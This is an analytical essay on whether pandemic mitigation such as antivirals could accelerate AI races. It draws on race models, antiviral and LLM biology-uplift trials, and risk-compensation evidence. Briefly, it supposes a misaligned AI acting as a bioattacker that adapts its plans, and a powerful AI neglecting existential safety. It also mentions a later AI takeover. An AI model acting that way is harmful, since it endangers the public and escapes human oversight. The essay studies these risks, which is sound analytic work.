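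*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence that position in a race matters. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and people also responded to their opponent's previous move. A laboratory game is very different from a government's decision about whether to deploy a weapon, but the results suggest that rivalry changes choices as well as attitudes to risk.

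### Why a warning accident may not slow a race

In these models, fear of disaster restrains the racers. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a winner-takes-all race it may restrain nobody. Two rivals can each deploy an AI system that costs *I* and is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first. It is safe with probability *π*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each side *D*. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the expected payoffs are:

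- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But the leader expects a net gain only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. When *V* is between these two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", each side rushes to deploy a system that it expects will leave it worse off.

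Suppose *I* is 10 and *π* is 80%. The last column shows what happens if each side still thinks its own system is 80% safe but thinks its rival's is only 70% safe.

| Cost of disaster to each side | Value at which rivals deploy | Value at which the leader breaks even | Value at which rivals deploy if each trusts itself more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 40 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 80 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 2.5 |

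In Tan's model, a warning accident that convinces everyone the harm from a disaster would be 80 instead of 40 doesn't delay deployment. If each side trusts itself more than the other side, the warning brings deployment forward, because letting the other side go first now looks even more dangerous. Tan concludes that a warning accident will slow the race only if it leads to rules that change the payoffs.

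Tan proposes two such rules. One makes the leader alone liable, so that liability no longer cancels out. The other guarantees the follower a share of the prize. If a disaster means a loss of 40 for each side, a share of about 31% would delay deployment until the two sides together expected to break even. These rules are more specific targets for accident leveraging than a general ban, though rivals would still have to agree to them.

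The same cancellation implies that making disasters less harmful can't speed up deployment, though Tan doesn't draw this conclusion. Reducing the harm from 40 to 20 doesn't change when rivals deploy, and if each side trusts itself more than its rival, the reduction makes both wait longer. So nobody can use this model to argue both that accidents won't slow the race and that making them less harmful will accelerate it. An antiviral would help patients without changing the race, unless it reduced the leader's liability payments.

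The cancellation depends on comparing only two options, going first and letting the rival go first, with the same odds of disaster in each. Both could also wait while safety research improves the odds. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins, if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Under those conditions, fear of disaster does hold rivals back, and mitigation could weaken that fear.

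### Rivals who can stop together

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines more closely when such restraint lasts. In its model, two firms keep developing until they choose to stop for good. Further development raises a firm's profits but also the hazard of a disaster that ends all profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops past the point where the hazard exceeds the rate at which more development would raise its profits.

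Suppose, using invented figures, that each year of development raises firms' profits by 10%, while the hazard starts at zero and grows by one percentage point a year. The firms stop after 10 years, having run a 39% risk of disaster. If a safety measure halves the hazard at every stage, they continue for 20 years, and the total risk rises to 63% despite the lower hazard at each stage.

That result holds only if the firms would otherwise have stopped. If each firm learns of the other's decision only after a long delay, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. In those equilibria, a lower hazard postpones the disaster without making either firm more reckless.

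*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and resume, and adds a safety threshold that rises steadily as research and institutions improve. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm is beyond the threshold. Firms race when the hazard beyond the threshold is low and pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and keeping to the threshold, which advances half as fast, would raise them by 5%. If the hazard beyond the threshold is constant, the firms do better by pacing together only when it exceeds 5% a year. A measure that lowers the hazard from 6% to 4% therefore removes their reason to pace. If they then race for ten years, the chance of disaster over that period rises from zero to about 33%.

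But if safety research speeds up so that the threshold advances at 80% of racing speed, pacing reduces the firms' growth by only two percentage points, and a 4% hazard is again enough to make it worthwhile. Measures that make disasters less damaging to the firms act like a lower hazard and encourage racing. Research that lets people handle more powerful systems safely raises the threshold, which encourages pacing. In the model, the threshold rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. This is its main weakness, because AI companies do much of the safety research themselves. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress.

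*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a safety requirement with a speed rule. In the model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A single rule for all three labs on how much computing power goes into making AI more capable would lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the risk to 4.1%. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, would lower the risk only to 53.6%.

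In Gan's model, safety spending helps, but far less than slowing down. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

The precise figures deserve little weight. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose the speed the scenario assumes. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no strength of competition leads them to choose it. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the most capable AI arrives, which people who fear a later takeover won't accept.

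### When going faster lowers the risk

In the models discussed so far, a faster race is more dangerous. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological growth typically makes an existential catastrophe less likely over the whole future, even if it temporarily raises the annual risk.

One reason is that society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a stage carries a 1% annual risk and lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 39%. If the stage lasts only 25 years and the annual risk stays the same, the total is about 22%. But if going twice as fast doubles the annual risk, the total is about 40%, almost the same as at the original speed. If it quadruples the annual risk, the total is about 64%. The meaning of the final risk in the one-developer model therefore depends on how long the danger lasts. Doubling the annual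 risk makes things worse if the danger never ends, but leaves the total risk roughly unchanged if the developer reaches safety in half the time.

Richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk can rise while society is poor and fall once it is rich enough to pay for protection. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a formula in which annual risk is proportional to *C*^*ε* × *x*^*β*. Here *C* is consumption, *x* is the share of output that society consumes rather than spends on safety, and *ε* and *β* measure how strongly each affects risk. With *ε* = 1 and *β* = 2, doubling *C* doubles the risk if *x* stays the same. To keep the risk constant, *x* would have to fall from 1 to about 0.71.

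The 2025 Marginal Revolution blog post *Existential Risk and Growth* reproduces the abstract of a newer version of the paper, which adds that stagnation isn't safe if any risky technology already exists. In that case, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. On this view, any extra growth from mitigation could be a second benefit.

That conclusion depends on someone choosing safety spending well. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of earlier work by Aschenbrenner, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that a powerful AI running the economy may underestimate existential risk and not pay for protection if its values became fixed before anyone realised that growth increases that risk.

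The result also concerns growth across all sectors, where vaccines, air filters and safety research speed up along with everything else. Mitigation that draws money into AI companies would speed up one technology, possibly the most dangerous one, while the defences lagged behind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is much less reassuring about that case.

### Whose losses mitigation reduces

The clearest difference between models in which mitigation backfires and those in which it helps is whether fear of an accident was holding developers back. If it was, making accidents less harmful makes developers less cautious, as happens with the two careful teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model and with firms that would otherwise limit their own speed. If developers are already going as fast as they can, or are held to a speed limit, mitigation reduces losses and changes little else.

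The effect on developers therefore depends on who bears the loss. A government's antiviral mainly protects the public. It changes an AI company's decisions only to the extent that the company expected to pay for the deaths through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. A company that expected to pay nothing has no reason to speed up when the drug becomes available. Liability for ordinary accidents makes companies more careful, but it also means that mitigation can make them less careful again.

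Lawmakers could avoid this by charging a company for the danger it creates instead of the damage that remains after others have reduced it. In the one-developer model, a company that has to pay the full *L* however well the drug works stays at its old speed, while the public's losses fall by half. Under Tan's version of liability, a company would similarly forfeit money for deploying an uncertified system whether or not a disaster followed. Courts would struggle to estimate how many people an outbreak would have killed without treatment, but even a rough estimate would preserve most of the incentive.

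## Clinical trials of antivirals and trials of AI help in biology

In the models above, mitigation removes a fixed share of the damage. For antivirals, researchers can measure that share in a randomised trial. Nirmatrelvir, a Covid-19 drug, prevented almost nine in ten hospital admissions and deaths in one trial and had no detectable effect on them in another, so the share depends heavily on who takes the drug and when.

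### How antivirals work

A virus reproduces by making a cell produce viral parts, and an antiviral blocks a step in that process. Nirmatrelvir inhibits a protease, an enzyme that the Covid-19 virus needs to replicate, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Patients take it with ritonavir, an HIV drug that keeps enough nirmatrelvir in the body for it to work. Pfizer sells the combination as Paxlovid. Baloxavir, an influenza drug, blocks a different enzyme and requires only one dose.

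Neither drug repairs damage the infection has already done, so doctors try to start treatment early. If the amount of virus in a patient grew tenfold a day at first, starting a drug two days sooner would mean treating a hundredth as much virus. An NHS summary (2022) describes timing as probably critical for nirmatrelvir, as for other antivirals.

### Preventing severe illness and death

*Oral Nirmatrelvir for High-Risk, Nonhospitalized Adults with Covid-19* (2022) describes EPIC-HR, the trial with the best result for nirmatrelvir. The trial enrolled 2,246 unvaccinated adults who had symptoms and were at high risk of severe disease. Half took nirmatrelvir and ritonavir twice a day for five days, and half took a placebo. Among those who started within three days of their first symptoms, the drug reduced the risk of hospitalisation for Covid-19 or death from any cause by 89%. All 13 deaths were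 in the placebo group.

Hammond, Leister-Tebbe and colleagues (2025) followed the patients for longer in *Alleviation of COVID-19 Symptoms and Reduction in Healthcare Utilization Among High-risk Patients*. They excluded two trial sites, one for breaking the rules of good clinical practice and one for unusual viral data, and the benefit remained. By week 24, 15 patients in the placebo group had died and none in the drug group. The drug reduced hospitalisation or death by 86% among patients who started within five days, only slightly less than among those who started within three. EPIC-HR therefore gives little sign that delaying treatment by a day or two makes much difference within that window, and it didn't include anyone who started later.

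EPIC-SR tested the same drug in 1,296 people at lower risk, who were either vaccinated with a risk factor or had no risk factor and no vaccine in the past year. According to *Nirmatrelvir for Vaccinated or Unvaccinated Adult Outpatients with Covid-19* (2024), symptoms took a median of 12 days to ease with the drug and 13 with the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. Five people in the drug group went to hospital or died, compared with ten in the placebo group. The drug may have halved the risk, or this difference may also be chance. Only one participant died, so, as the American Academy of Family Physicians notes, the trial can't show whether the drug prevents deaths in such people.

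Two later trials, PANORAMIC in the United Kingdom and CanTreatCOVID in Canada, enrolled mostly vaccinated people who were over 50 or had other illnesses. *Oral Nirmatrelvir–Ritonavir for Covid-19 in Higher-Risk Outpatients* (Butler, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports no reduction in hospitalisation or death in either trial. Neither trial used a placebo, so patients knew whether they were taking the drug, and both trials counted unplanned hospital stays for any cause.

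| Trial | Patients | Hospitalisation or death with the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-HR, start within 5 days | Unvaccinated, high risk | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| EPIC-SR | Lower risk | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| PANORAMIC | Mostly vaccinated, higher risk | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| CanTreatCOVID | Mostly vaccinated, higher risk | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The risk for people who took the drug is almost the same in every row, but the risk for people who didn't take it fell. In EPIC-HR, doctors had to treat about 18 patients to keep one from being hospitalised or dying. By the later trials, vaccines and earlier infections had apparently removed most of the danger, so the drug had little left to prevent. In PANORAMIC, it still lowered the amount of virus in patients' noses and throats, but this didn't lead to fewer hospital stays.

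For an engineered pandemic, EPIC-HR is probably the better guide, because a new virus would meet a population without immunity. The review *Antivirals Targeting Coronavirus RNA-Dependent RNA Polymerase and Main Protease* supports this reading, reporting that the drug's effect in EPIC-HR was larger in patients who had no antibodies at the start. The larger effect in people without prior immunity is encouraging for ordinary mitigation.

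### Preventing spread

A drug that keeps patients alive doesn't necessarily keep them from infecting others. Researchers can test whether a drug protects against spread by treating either the sick person or the people who live with them.

The CENTERSTONE trial tested whether treating influenza patients with baloxavir protects the people they live with. Monto and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Baloxavir Treatment in Preventing Transmission of Influenza*, gave baloxavir or a placebo to 1,457 patients in 15 countries within 48 hours of their first symptoms, then tested their household contacts. By day 5, an estimated 9.5% of contacts had caught the virus from patients on baloxavir, compared with 13.4% from patients on the placebo, a reduction of 29% (confidence interval 12% to 45%). For infections that caused symptoms, the reduction was 24%, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

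CENTERSTONE provides little evidence about deaths, because it excluded patients at high risk of complications. It also counted infections only within households, where about a third of influenza transmission takes place. A patient who spent two days at work before starting treatment may have infected colleagues whom the trial did not count.

The EPIC-PEP trial tested nirmatrelvir in healthy people who had recently been near a household member with Covid-19. In *Oral Nirmatrelvir-Ritonavir as Postexposure Prophylaxis for Covid-19* (2024), 2.6% of those who took it for five days fell ill, compared with 2.4% of those who took it for ten days and 3.9% of those who took a placebo. The differences from placebo weren't statistically significant. For the five-day course, the data fit anything from a 58% reduction in the risk of illness to a 17% increase.

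Ensitrelvir, which blocks the same viral enzyme, did better. In *Ensitrelvir for Covid-19 Postexposure Prophylaxis in Household Contacts*, Hayden, Shinkai and colleagues found that 2.9% of contacts who took it fell ill, compared with 9.0% on the placebo. Nobody in either group was hospitalized with Covid-19 or died of it, so the trial shows that the drug protects against illness but can't show whether it prevents deaths. It's hard to say why the two drugs' results differed. Ensitrelvir may be better at preventing illness, but participants also had to start within 72 hours of the patient's first symptoms, whereas EPIC-PEP allowed 96 hours after exposure. Illness was also more common in the ensitrelvir trial's placebo group than in EPIC-PEP's, which made an effect easier to detect.

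### Saving lives while an epidemic grows

Suppose 10 million people catch a virus that kills 2% of them. Without treatment, 200,000 die. If a drug prevents 80% of deaths but reaches only half the patients, 120,000 still die: 100,000 untreated and 20,000 treated. Getting the existing drug to everyone would save another 80,000 people, while further laboratory work that made it 100% effective would save another 20,000 if it still reached only half the patients.

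Suppose that each case infects 2.5 other people, and that the drug also reduces transmission by 30% in the half of cases it reaches, close to the CENTERSTONE result. Average transmission falls by 15%, so each case still infects about 2.1 people and the epidemic keeps growing. Even if every patient took the drug, each would infect 1.75 others. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection would bring about 9,500 new cases without the drug and about 1,900 with it. With the drug, the epidemic would reach 9,500 new cases a round only about two rounds later.

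The standard equation for the final size of an epidemic gives the long-run effect. If *R* is the number of people each case infects at the start, and people neither change their behaviour nor get vaccinated, the share *z* of the population that eventually catches the virus satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*).

With *R* at 2.5, about 89% of people are infected. Reducing *R* by 15% lowers that to about 83%. In the example, infections would fall from 10 million to about 9.3 million and deaths from 120,000 to about 111,000, so nearly all the lives saved come from treating patients rather than from slowing the spread.

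The same drug prevents a far larger share of infections when a virus spreads less easily. If *R* starts at 1.3, reducing it by 15% lowers the share of people infected from about 42% to 18%. This helps explain a forecast that Monto and colleagues cite, in which treating 30% of influenza patients with baloxavir within 48 hours reduces the number of cases by 38%. If each treated patient transmits 29% less, treating 30% of patients cuts total transmission by only 9%, but a small cut can prevent many cases of seasonal influenza because each case infects few others.

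An antiviral could also stop an outbreak that other measures had only slowed. If better ventilation and isolation halved the average number of people each patient infects, from 2.5 to 1.25, a drug that reached every patient would lower it to about 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink.

### When the drug doesn't exist, arrive or work

All these figures depend on having a drug for the virus. Covid-19 spread around the world in early 2020, but EPIC-HR didn't enrol its first patients until July 2021. The US Food and Drug Administration approved ensitrelvir for people exposed to Covid-19 on May 29, 2026, making it the first pill in the country for that purpose, according to epocrates. CENTERSTONE recruited patients from 2019 to 2024 but had none in the 2020–2021 influenza season. Even if researchers could design a drug in a day, they would still need sick people to test it on and time to observe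 the results.

Patients also have to get the drug in time, which means noticing symptoms, taking a test and finding a doctor or pharmacy. In PANORAMIC, participants started treatment a median of four days after their first symptoms, even though couriers brought the pills to their homes. Some people can't take nirmatrelvir because ritonavir interferes with their other medicines. Older patients with several illnesses are more likely to have this problem and more likely to need treatment. Supply can run out too. The Canadian trial stopped recruiting partly because its drug supply ended in May 2024.

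Viruses can become resistant during treatment. In CENTERSTONE, this happened in 15 of the 208 baloxavir patients whose samples the researchers compared, including 4 of 25 children under 12. The researchers found no resistant virus in household contacts. This is reassuring about influenza under ordinary conditions, but it can't be used to predict how a virus deliberately made resistant would behave.

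Broad-spectrum drugs, which work against many viruses, would make a stockpile harder for an attacker to get around. The existing candidates are broad only within a family of viruses. Nirmatrelvir is active against human coronaviruses in the laboratory. Baloxavir stops avian influenza viruses from replicating in the laboratory, according to Michigan Medicine's *Drug that treats flu shows additional benefit of protecting close contacts*, though nobody had tested it in infected birds or cattle. Neither result suggests that the drug would protect against an unrelated virus.

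Another approach is to protect people before they are exposed. BioWorld reported in January 2025 that the drug company Shionogi had won a US government agreement worth $375 million to develop a long-acting injection against Covid-19. If it works, people who receive it won't need to recognise symptoms quickly or reach a pharmacy during an outbreak. But it would help against the next dangerous virus only if that virus is a coronavirus, which governments would have to guess in advance.

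### What AI added for novices in a laboratory

One trial has tested part of a different question, whether AI makes an outbreak more likely. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly gave about half of 153 people with little laboratory experience access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The others had the internet without AI.

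In the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

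The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), a difference close to statistical significance. AI users also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

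Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 novices could complete those tasks without AI, about 87 could with it, but the true number might be anywhere from 46 to 155.

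The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic effect than against a smaller one that would still be worrying. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the finding of "no significant difference" is not very reassuring.

They report that the models often gave the AI users incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and that novices couldn't easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells than those who used it less. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's point that the need for practical skill remains an obstacle, at least for beginners using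 those models.

But those models are now more than a year old. Participants had OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 from the start, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Better models could stop making mistakes such as wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make far fewer errors of this kind. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the best AI. Real attackers might also have more training or time, but they would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants, and then combine the separate tasks into one project.

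Drug developers aren't novices either. Hong and colleagues contrast their result with recent demonstrations of AI systems helping trained researchers work faster, and suggest that experts benefit more because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. A larger benefit to experts would favour defence if most of them work on treatments, which seems likely, but it would favour attackers if one skilled person with AI could now do what used to take a team. Even with faster discovery, trials like CENTERSTONE would still take years, although a government facing a deadly pandemic might accept weaker evidence and start giving people a drug sooner.

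### Attackers, extinction and behaviour

A clinical trial measures how well a drug works against a disease that patients already have, but an attacker can choose which disease to use. Suppose a stockpiled drug prevents 80% of deaths among patients who get it, and half of patients get it. The drug then reduces deaths by 40% in an outbreak it can treat. If attackers who know about the stockpile choose a treatable virus only a quarter of the time, the drug reduces deaths by 10% on average, assuming the viruses are equally deadly. A trial can't measure how often attackers will choose a treatable virus, because that depends on what they know and can make. If the attacker is a misaligned AI that keeps adjusting its plans, even an estimate that was right last year might be wrong now.

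Researchers also can't run a trial to test whether a measure prevents a final catastrophe, because a trial compares many outcomes and we have only one world. If a measure would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 worlds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. They therefore have to use judgment to decide whether several defences together would keep enough people alive while somebody was trying to defeat them.

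The best drug trials also can't show whether people take more risks once they know they have protection. EPIC-HR, EPIC-SR, EPIC-PEP and CENTERSTONE were all double-blind, so neither the participants nor the investigators knew who was taking the drug. Blinding gives a cleaner estimate of what a drug does in the body, but it also means that no patient could decide to visit elderly relatives because they knew they were taking the drug.

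## Evidence from other fields on whether protection increases risk-taking

To find out whether protection makes people take more risks, researchers have to study people who know they are protected. Economists and doctors have studied drivers, opioid users and people at risk of HIV in this way. None of these studies is about AI development, but they show how much these groups changed their behaviour, and under what conditions.

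### Four degrees of offset

Risk compensation can cancel none, some or all of a safety measure's benefit, or even make the measure harmful overall. In a hypothetical country, 1,000 serious car accidents a year kill 80 people inside cars and 20 pedestrians. A new device reduces deaths inside cars from 80 to 30 per 1,000 accidents but does not protect pedestrians. Its effect on total deaths depends on how many more accidents drivers have once they feel safer.

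| Offset | Accidents | Deaths in cars | Pedestrian deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the device | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| None | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Partial | 1,500 | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Full | 2,000 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Larger than the benefit | 2,500 | 75 | 50 | 125 |

People in cars are safer than before in every row, but pedestrians are worse off as soon as drivers take any extra risk. In AI, extra risk-taking that offsets only part of the protection could likewise leave fewer deaths from outbreaks but raise the risk of a final catastrophe, as in the model of a single developer choosing its speed.

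### Seat belts and safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and several other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman analysed trends in road deaths alongside economic and other variables. His most confident conclusion, in a 1975 paper, was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). According to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman thought additional deaths outside cars had fully offset the benefit to people inside them.

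Most later estimates are smaller than Peltzman's. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated his basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the engineering benefits seemed to be much larger. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found an important offset, though they couldn't estimate its size precisely. According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests have found some offsetting behaviour, but they relied on aggregate data, which makes it hard to tell what individual drivers did.

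*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) isolates the effect better by using the fact that US states passed seat-belt laws at different times. Every state except New Hampshire passed one between 1984 and 1997. The paper first estimates how much the laws raised seat-belt use, then how much the extra use changed deaths. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points. Laws that let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else raised it by about 11.

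Cohen and Einav found that more seat-belt use was associated with fewer deaths inside cars, once they allowed for people being more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. They estimated that raising national use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. Without that adjustment, states with more seat-belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, which could be mistaken for a sign of reckless driving.

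They found no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who would suffer from careless driving without benefiting from belts, but this doesn't show that the effect is zero. In one version of their analysis, the best estimate works out to about 13 additional deaths outside cars for every 100 lives saved inside them, with an uncertainty range that extends to about 40. In another version, deaths outside cars fell slightly. The results are therefore good evidence that riskier driving doesn't fully offset the lives saved by belts, but they are compatible with a modest offset.

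In one set of Cohen and Einav's estimates, deaths among people outside cars were about 9% higher under the stricter seat-belt laws. This result is still unexplained, but they doubt that reckless driving was the cause, since the effect disappeared when they specified the equation differently and didn't show up in their estimates based on seat-belt use.

FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Anderson and colleagues replicated the laws' main benefit in 2023, finding that stricter seat belt laws were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among car occupants.

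### Naloxone and opioid use

Naloxone is closer to the kind of mitigation at issue in AI, because it acts only after an overdose has begun, and can reverse it if given quickly. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* (Fischer, Asher and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of community programmes. Where programmes gave naloxone to people who use drugs, about 98% of the overdose victims treated with it survived. Some would have survived anyway, and many programmes learned the outcome only if participants came back, so the figure is not the share of deaths that naloxone prevents.

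The best-known evidence for risk compensation is *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018). The study compared states that passed laws making naloxone easier to get at different times, and looked mainly at cities. After the laws took effect, opioid-related emergency visits rose by 15% and opioid-related theft by 30%, while opioid deaths didn't change on average. In the Midwest, deaths rose by 14%. On these figures, increased risk-taking fully offset naloxone's benefit nationally and exceeded it in the Midwest.

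But more emergency visits don't necessarily mean that people became more reckless. Doleac and Mukherjee point out that naloxone also keeps drug users alive, and some of them go on using drugs and stealing to pay for them. Someone who would have died at home may also end up in hospital instead. The study can't separate these effects from riskier drug use. It also can't show directly how much more naloxone people got in most places, because local distribution data were rarely available. If a law made few additional doses available, deaths would also stay unchanged. In Baltimore, however, one programme went from distributing about 42 kits a month to 769 after Maryland changed its law.

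By contrast, *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites analyses in which naloxone laws reduced overdose deaths by 9% to 14%. Route Fifty's *Naloxone Access Associated With Decline in Overdose Deaths* (2017) reports on one such paper, which also found no evidence that recreational use of prescription painkillers increased. Doleac and Mukherjee argue that their monthly local data are more precise than that paper's annual state data, and that they controlled for more of the other opioid laws passed around the same time.

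By contrast, *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* reports more deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids after several kinds of drug law, including naloxone laws. Most states passed naloxone laws in 2014 or later, and deaths involving fentanyl, a very potent synthetic opioid, began rising rapidly in 2015. This timing makes the effect of the laws hard to separate from that of a more dangerous drug supply.

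The data behind the risk-compensation result have since been challenged. Doleac and Mukherjee had already softened their conclusion in the published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), writing that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction". Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, then reported that some of the law dates were wrong, that nobody could verify the origin of the Google search data and that the statistical inference was invalid. After correcting these problems, he found no increase in emergency admissions, a result he called "a very precise zero" in an interview for Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*.

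Studies that follow individual people support his conclusion. *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?* (Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues, 2022) reviewed seven studies with 2,578 participants in take-home naloxone programmes. Five of the studies measured heroin use, and none found an overall increase among its participants. None of the seven was a randomised trial, and people who join such a programme may be unusually careful. Still, the evidence now suggests little or no offsetting increase in drug use. It is less clear how many deaths the laws themselves prevented.

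### HIV drugs and sexual behaviour

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. PrEP is prevention rather than mitigation, but it could also increase risk-taking, because people who feel safe may stop using condoms. *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis* describes a French survey in which up to 27% of men who have sex with men said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42% said they might use them less.

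The early trials found no such change. For example, *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) reported none in a large placebo-controlled trial. But this was weak evidence because the trial, like the antiviral trials, was blinded. For the same reason, *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* rules out placebo-controlled trials as a way to measure risk compensation.

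*Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* describes a trial designed to get around this problem. Researchers randomly assigned 544 men in England to start PrEP immediately or after a year. Every man knew which group he was in, so the result included the effect of any extra risks the men took because they were on PrEP. Within two years of the first enrolment, the trial's steering committee had seen enough evidence of effectiveness to recommend offering PrEP to the men who were still waiting. Any increase in risk-taking therefore did not fully offset PrEP's protection against HIV.

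How much behaviour changes depends on who takes the drug:

- **Couples in Kenya and Uganda.** In *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation*, one partner in each couple had HIV and the other started PrEP. The share of couples having sex without condoms fell from 65% to 32% within a month.
- **Sex workers in Senegal.** *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, a randomised trial, found no evidence that PrEP reduced condom use. The women also received advice to keep using condoms, and free condoms were available.
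- **Young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles.** In *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence*, men reported about 2.5 more partners without condoms per six months while on PrEP. Their rates of the two infections in the title didn't rise.

A 2018 systematic review of 17 cohorts of men who have sex with men found more sex without condoms and more diagnoses of other sexually transmitted infections, according to *Sexual behaviour and incidence of sexually transmitted infections*. Half the studies lasted six months or less. A more recent review of West and Central Africa, *HIV Preventive Measures’ Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, found some signs of the same behaviour but little data.

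Overall, the evidence supports the view that increased risk-taking offsets none of PrEP's protection in some groups and part of it in others, and PrEP still prevents HIV. Other infections are the equivalent of the pedestrians, since PrEP doesn't protect against them. If PrEP cut the chance of catching HIV by 90% per encounter and people doubled their risky encounters, HIV infections would fall by 80%, but exposure to other infections would double.

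Doleac and Mukherjee cite a 2006 study by Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman, which found that breakthroughs in treatment for people who already had HIV more than doubled patients' number of sexual partners and contributed to a large rise in new infections. Better health may explain part of the change. The treatment protected the patients, but the additional risk fell largely on their partners.

### What carries over to AI developers

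Small average effects among drivers or patients are less reassuring for AI, where only a few companies make the important decisions. Seat belts still save many lives even if one driver in a hundred becomes reckless after getting one. But if one of five leading AI companies responds to better defences by releasing a system it would otherwise have held back, that release could determine what happens to everyone.

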